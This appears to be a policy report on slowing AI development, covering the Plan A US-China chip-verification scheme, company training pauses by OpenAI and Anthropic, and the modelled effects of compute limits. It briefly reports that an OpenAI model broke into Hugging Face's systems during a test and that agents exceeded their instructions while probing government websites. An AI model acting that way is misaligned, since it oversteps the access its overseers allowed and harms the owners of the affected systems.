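The most detailed scheme for such a treaty is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. They take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can inspect.

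To convert a data centre to serving only, engineers would remove its backend network, cap the remaining traffic and wipe the machines' memory at intervals. Taps would record the traffic for replay. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology could be ready in one to two years.

None of these measures affects chips that inspectors never find. The plan's designers estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the agreement, without giving the US clear evidence. This is their 80% range, and it assumes competent work on both sides. The hidden chips can train at full speed, which limits how much there is to gain from slowing the others. If u is the undeclared share of all computing and S the slowdown factor for the rest, then

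**remaining training capacity = u + (1 − u) ÷ S**

| Slowdown of declared chips | Capacity left if 0.1% is undeclared | Capacity left if 1.4% is undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 0.20% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 times | 0.11% | 1.4% |

At a slowdown of 1,000 times, the declared chips contribute about as much compute as the undeclared 0.1%. Slowing the declared chips another tenfold removes less than half of the remaining compute. The 0.1% figure is the optimistic end of the range. If 1.4% of chips are undeclared, the two contributions are equal at a slowdown of about 70 times, and a verifier should spend any extra money on finding undeclared chips.

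A small share can still be a lot of computing. The designers' median estimate for a hidden Chinese project was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, before allowing for the chance of discovery. At 40% utilisation, these could complete the reference run in 19 days. The share is small only because the scenario assumes that the world will have far more chips when the agreement starts.

*Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The estimate depends heavily on the project's algorithms, which, unlike chips, it can copy from published research. The plan would therefore slow algorithmic research and let progress come mainly from adding chips at inspected sites.

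The search for undeclared compute relies mostly on old methods. Inspectors can compare factory output with the chips they have counted, and look for unexplained electricity use. Satellite images, informants and intelligence agencies can point them to particular buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements, since neither is robust enough to be a separate layer of verification.

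### The critics and the replies

Supporters call Plan A trustless, meaning it should work even if each country expects the other to cheat. Friedman rejects the word because each side would still have to trust the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. The signature check on the H200 supports his point about baselines, because a small amount of training in the first recording was enough to make the check give a wrong result.

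Technical measures can reduce the need for these kinds of trust. Each country can install its own taps and shapers, watch the other's equipment through passive splitters, and see only hashes of most records. Inspectors from both countries could supervise the first recordings. These measures address concerns about hardware better than concerns about people, because someone still has to decide what a failed check means.

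A mismatch might come from a bug, a faulty chip or an attempt to cheat. False alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks won't deter cheating if the developer can blame every mismatch on a fault. The two sides would have to measure the normal rate of errors beforehand and agree on how far an investigation may go at each stage.

Friedman also points out that, by the plan's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet, and that the designers rate core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. The scenario nevertheless goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. According to Friedman, individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and in their analysis, the agreement has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage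 within ten years.

Friedman's deeper objection is that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule as the balance of power changes. *Introducing Plan A* replies that China would have a reason, because it is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. Friedman answers that this also makes the deal hard for Washington to accept. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that the plan explains at length how to make computing visible but has no procedures for making decisions. For a rate limit, those procedures would include rules for who may raise or lower the limit and what happens when the two countries disagree.

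Another criticism came from a commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement, who expects researchers to find an algorithm so efficient that a dangerous model could run on modest hardware, and would restrict the publication of AI research. The group replied that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. It is open to stricter measures if there is enough political support, but worries that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If an algorithm that efficient did appear, counting chips would no longer protect anyone, however well inspectors did it.

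Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as advance notices, managed visits to declared civilian clusters and shared tests for a few catastrophic abilities. These would also let engineers find faults in the equipment before a treaty depended on it.

### Prototypes and talks

Engineers have begun to build parts of such a system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200 chips. The company is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including failures. These projects are tiny compared with a data centre of 83,000 GPUs, but the attack tests should provide evidence from people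 trying to defeat the equipment, which most of the proposals lack.

Diplomacy has moved more slowly. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Such a channel helps governments talk after an incident, but it gives neither side a right to inspect the other's data centres. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump ruled out slowing down, saying that the US was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up".

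In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

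## How much limits slow AI development, and at what cost

No government limits how fast a company may train its models, so the only slowdowns to study are those companies have imposed on themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training in the second half of 2026. Forecasts of how long such measures delay AI development range from a few days to several years, depending mostly on whether a limit affects one training run or a company's whole research effort.

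### What companies have done

OpenAI acted first. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that smaller training runs continued. In July, one of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. OpenAI was also worried about an upcoming model, Astra, which seemed close to the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. The hold on the largest run lasted a few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and the company released it anyway.

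A second pause followed in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. The company promised to resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and it expects to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI has since described this as a halt to training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", without giving a figure.

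Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research continues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic moved staff to security work, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

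Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a longer wait as one of five principles for legislation. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

Outsiders can confirm little of this because the accounts of both companies' pauses come from the companies themselves. OpenAI would not say when its August slowdown began or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report. OpenAI itself complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

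The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic's speed before the delay. The evaluation organisation METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He says publishing the causes of the speedup would have shown other developers how to go faster.

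METR finished its review a month before Amodei announced the delay, so the review can't confirm it, but it does give a sense of scale. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, so six weeks is roughly the interval between models. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators inside the company, as Amodei had proposed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks their access falls short of an employee's because the company also wants to protect its intellectual property.

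### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

During the delay in pretraining, Anthropic's staff and its existing models keep working on better algorithms, and the run that starts in January can use any they find. The next model may well arrive six weeks late, but later models are delayed much less.

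A post on the forum LessWrong, *How slower does takeoff go with 10× less compute?*, uses a modified version of the group's model that makes this easier to see. It treats all of a company's training as one continuous run:

**effective compute = sum over time of (training speed × software efficiency)**

Software efficiency is how much each FLOP achieves compared with 2025 methods. A pause in training removes six weeks of training from the total. At first, those weeks are a noticeable share of the total, but they matter less over time because better algorithms make each later week add more than the one before.

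Suppose that training speed stays constant and software efficiency grows tenfold a year, about the current rate according to the post. The effect of a six-week pause then depends on how far away a milestone was:

| When the company would have reached the milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 42 days |
| 6 months after the start | about 15 days |
| 12 months after the start | about 5 days |
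| 15 months after the start | just under 3 days |

This illustration, which is not Lifland's own calculation, shows how 42 days can shrink to two or three. It leaves out two opposing effects. A company can use the freed-up chips for experiments, which speeds up research, but it also has to wait longer for its next model to help with that research.

The delay may have given Anthropic six weeks to protect its systems while barely slowing its long-term progress. That is good for Anthropic, but it makes the delay a poor model for a rule meant to slow the whole field.

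### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Lifland expects a longer delay from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up as AI takes over AI development. He estimates that it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

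The wait applies to every new model, whereas a delay to pretraining happens only once. The wait also limits how much AI can help researchers, and METR considers that help the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration. The later milestone is delayed more, presumably because AI does more of the research by then. These estimates are medians of wide distributions. Those for the longer wait also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The effect would be smaller if a company could update a model without starting a new wait.

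A stricter version of the same idea, from AI Futures Project, would bar models less than nine months old from assisting AI research. The group projects that progress under this rule would be faster than under a compute allocation rule at low levels of AI ability, and slower at high levels.

This is because using a nine-month-old model matters little when models improve slowly and do only part of the research. When progress speeds up, a model that old is a much weaker assistant than the newest one. At the doubled pace that METR found, a nine-month-old model is as far behind as an 18-month-old model was before October 2025. If the pace doubled again, it would be as far behind as a three-year-old model was then.

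The rule therefore tightens automatically as the danger of runaway self-improvement grows. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since the rule would have little effect if they are right. The rule would also give the public access to models before companies could use them for research, and postpone the point at which a model could sabotage work on its successor. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be desirable but would give companies more ways to evade the rule.

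### Cutting the compute for research

To develop models, a company uses compute mainly for experiments, AI systems that do research, and final training runs. A rate limit on the largest run affects only the last of these, so the search for better algorithms can continue.

A compute allocation rule reduces all three. For its August projections, AI Futures Project assumed the rule would leave 5% of compute for capabilities and would start when AI could do all of a company's software engineering. The group then ran its model with the median assumptions of two members, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo.

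This rule adds most of the extra time while AI is at relatively low levels of ability, because slowing every stage by the same factor lengthens the slow stages most. If an early stage takes 12 months at full speed and a later one takes two, then at a fifth of the speed the early stage takes 48 months longer and the later one eight months longer. The group considers this a drawback because it would rather have the extra time late in the process, when the risks are greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

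The LessWrong post estimates the effect of such cuts by comparing two companies whose compute has stopped growing, one with a tenth as much compute for research and development as the other. The company with less compute progresses about six times more slowly, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut comes two years before AI can automate coding, the median estimate is about five times.

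Progress doesn't stay ten times slower because the company keeps finding better algorithms. Right after the cut, it trains with a tenth of the FLOP, and progress falls by the same factor. Each later improvement then makes the remaining FLOP more valuable, so the speed partly recovers. The equations in the post imply

**slowdown = k^((a + b) ÷ (1 + b))**

where k is the size of the cut, a measures how strongly research depends on compute for experiments, and b measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If b is very large, a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower. If b is close to zero, progress slows only as much as the research does.

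In the earlier example of a company with a million GPUs, the allocation rule cut its compute for capabilities about sevenfold, after allowing for the help from safety research. By the post's median estimate, this would make progress almost five times slower, with a range of about three to six. In an AI Futures Project example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work. At the reduced speed, this would take seven years.

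The result depends heavily on a, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. They also assume that a company never has to restart training from scratch. If it did, a real cut would be more damaging. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), a forecast from outside the group, gives compute even more weight. It finds that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. This follows from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

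METR's findings provide some evidence for both views. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in its training compute, so better use of AI can matter a lot. But employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only doubled. They may have been waiting for experiments, which need chips. Their estimates may also have been wrong, and METR considered their informal answers very weak evidence.

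### What happens when a limit ends

A limit may only delay progress, which then comes all at once when the limit ends. Forecasters call the built-up potential for such a jump an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a jump: someone must suddenly lift or evade the limit, and progress must be able to catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

How far AI progress can catch up after a limit ends depends on the type of limit. Suppose that the compute available for a single run would have grown fourfold a year, the low end of the recent trend. When a fixed total cap ends after two years, a developer can immediately start a run 16 times larger than before. The same is true after a two-year pause on all training, but developers would also have new algorithms that they would already have used under a cap. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months,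 these algorithms make each FLOP about six times as effective, so the first run after the pause could have about 100 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

| Limit that ends | Immediate change in the largest possible run or in research compute |
|---|---|
| Rate limit that halved the speed of a run | 2 times the speed |
| Allocation rule that left 5% for capabilities, in the million-GPU example | about 15 times the research compute |
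| Fixed total cap, after two years | 16 times the compute |
| Pause on all training, after two years | about 100 times the effective compute |

A run of that size would still take weeks or months, which gives governments some time to react. The supply of chips might also grow more slowly during a pause, since companies would have less reason to buy them. Under an allocation rule, companies would still have a reason to buy chips, because customers pay for them, and a company could move those chips back to research within days. Stockpiled training data would shorten the preparation for the first new run.

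AI Futures Project calls the unused computing "dry tinder" and worries about it most under international agreements, which could last for many years. Domestic rules would probably last about a year, so less unused computing would build up. The group's scenario *AI 2040* includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, to discourage a country from abandoning an international agreement and racing ahead.

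To avoid a sudden end to limits, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that a government can vary. It warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may leave less time during that period, when time is most valuable. On this view, an early pause is useful mainly if governments spend it preparing for a slower release.

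### Lost benefits

The most direct harm from a slowdown is that it delays the benefits of more capable AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a US policy organisation, Fist and Khan mention new cures and cheap robotic labour, and don't think anyone should slow AI lightly. Amodei shares this concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

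Supporters of limits reply that existing models would stay available. 80,000 Hours points out that a ban on building more powerful models would not affect anyone's use of ChatGPT. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* adds that current abilities could drive years of innovation and growth as companies build more data centres. Rules requiring companies to allocate more of their compute to customers might even speed this up. If Anthropic had to raise that share from 27% to 70%, it would have 2.6 times as much compute for customers.

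The reply works for benefits that depend on wider use of today's models, but not for a medical discovery that only a better model could make. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many such discoveries would be lost to a year's delay, or how much the delay would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are not certain that the benefits of a slowdown outweigh its harms. They propose preparing the tools for a slowdown now and using them only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then have to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading existing AI.

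A company that slows down alone can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Anthropic's shares, however, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors will accept slowdowns, because it covers one day's trading in a newly listed company and a delay of only six weeks.

### The lead over China

Amodei accepts that China limits how much the United States can slow down alone. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, goes further, putting the US lead at six to nine months and arguing that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

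That argument assumes that Chinese companies wouldn't slow down if American companies did. But Chinese developers train on the answers of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training material for less a few months after American companies paid full price. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that leading US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute. AI Futures Project likewise estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped, although the current gap in ability is only four to eight months.

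ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. If Chinese companies kept dividing their compute as American companies do now, a fifteenfold cut in American research compute would remove almost the whole sixteenfold advantage, while a sevenfold cut would leave American companies with about twice as much as Chinese companies. A seven-year transition would outlast a lead of about one year, so AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them.

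A rule that delayed releases but not development would conflict less with the race between American and Chinese companies. If American companies kept each new model private for six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to copy during that time. But the rule would give outsiders no extra time before the models exist, and the companies that made them could still use them internally to build the next ones.

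Racing to build AI also carries a security risk, because American companies can't yet protect their models against a determined government. AI Futures Project argues that if these companies quickly build models with dangerous abilities, China may steal them. Slower development with better security could leave the United States further ahead. Anthropic says its newest protections have cut the data that others can harvest from its models by 90 to 99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them.

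In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a larger lead would make the US comfortable slowing down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Without a number, "get ahead first" can justify postponing a slowdown forever. A government could address this by deciding in advance what lead it requires and who measures it.

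Trying to secure a lead may also make an agreement harder to reach. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei wants to slow American AI and widen the gap with China at the same time, partly through export controls. It describes a game-theoretic model in which a country that is behind stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Export controls give the United States time, but China then has reason to suspect any limit that comes with them.

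### Large companies and governments

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want limits to protect themselves. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally capture the regulation that governs them. Amodei also wants an exemption from competition law so that companies can agree on limits. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing despite his worries. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank regulators, because the regulators can rely on serious government penalties.

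The effect on competition depends on the rule. A ceiling on total compute or model ability would stop the leading companies first, and smaller ones could catch up until they reached it too. A rule with high fixed costs for audits and paperwork would favour large companies unless it exempted small ones. An allocation rule would reduce every company's research by a similar proportion, but the company with the most chips would still have the most left. Fist and colleagues would reject any measure that systematically disadvantages more cautious companies or concentrates power in a few of them. A private agreement among the leading companies would be hard to reconcile with that condition, because those companies would decide how fast their rivals could move.

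Giving the decision to a government creates a different danger, because it could decide arbitrarily or in secret. Amodei would let the state block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent such decisions. Lifland expects the judgements to be disputed anyway, because the science of measuring these risks is immature. He still prefers government decisions to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

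Limits on compute leave officials less discretion than limits on risk, which is a good reason to start with compute. Fist and colleagues also warn that if AI causes serious disruption before limits are in place, public anger could lead to cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

### Limits or a ban

Others think all these limits are too weak. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop AI development altogether. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind. The forecast of two to three days supports his view that delaying one run achieves little, but it is not evidence against a strict allocation rule, which could slow progress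 several-fold in the same group's modelling.

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would support one that included everybody. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would find out in time that it couldn't.

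An international pause is the hardest form of restraint to achieve. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more optimistic about domestic rules than about agreements between countries, but fairly pessimistic about both. It notes that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world, and that the concentrated chip supply gives governments leverage.

The two sides differ most on how long safety research will take. If companies need only months to secure their systems and improve their monitoring, a waiting period or a moderate cut in research compute could give them that time before the American lead runs out. Lifland expects it to take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. If he is right, no purely American limit would last long enough, however strict.
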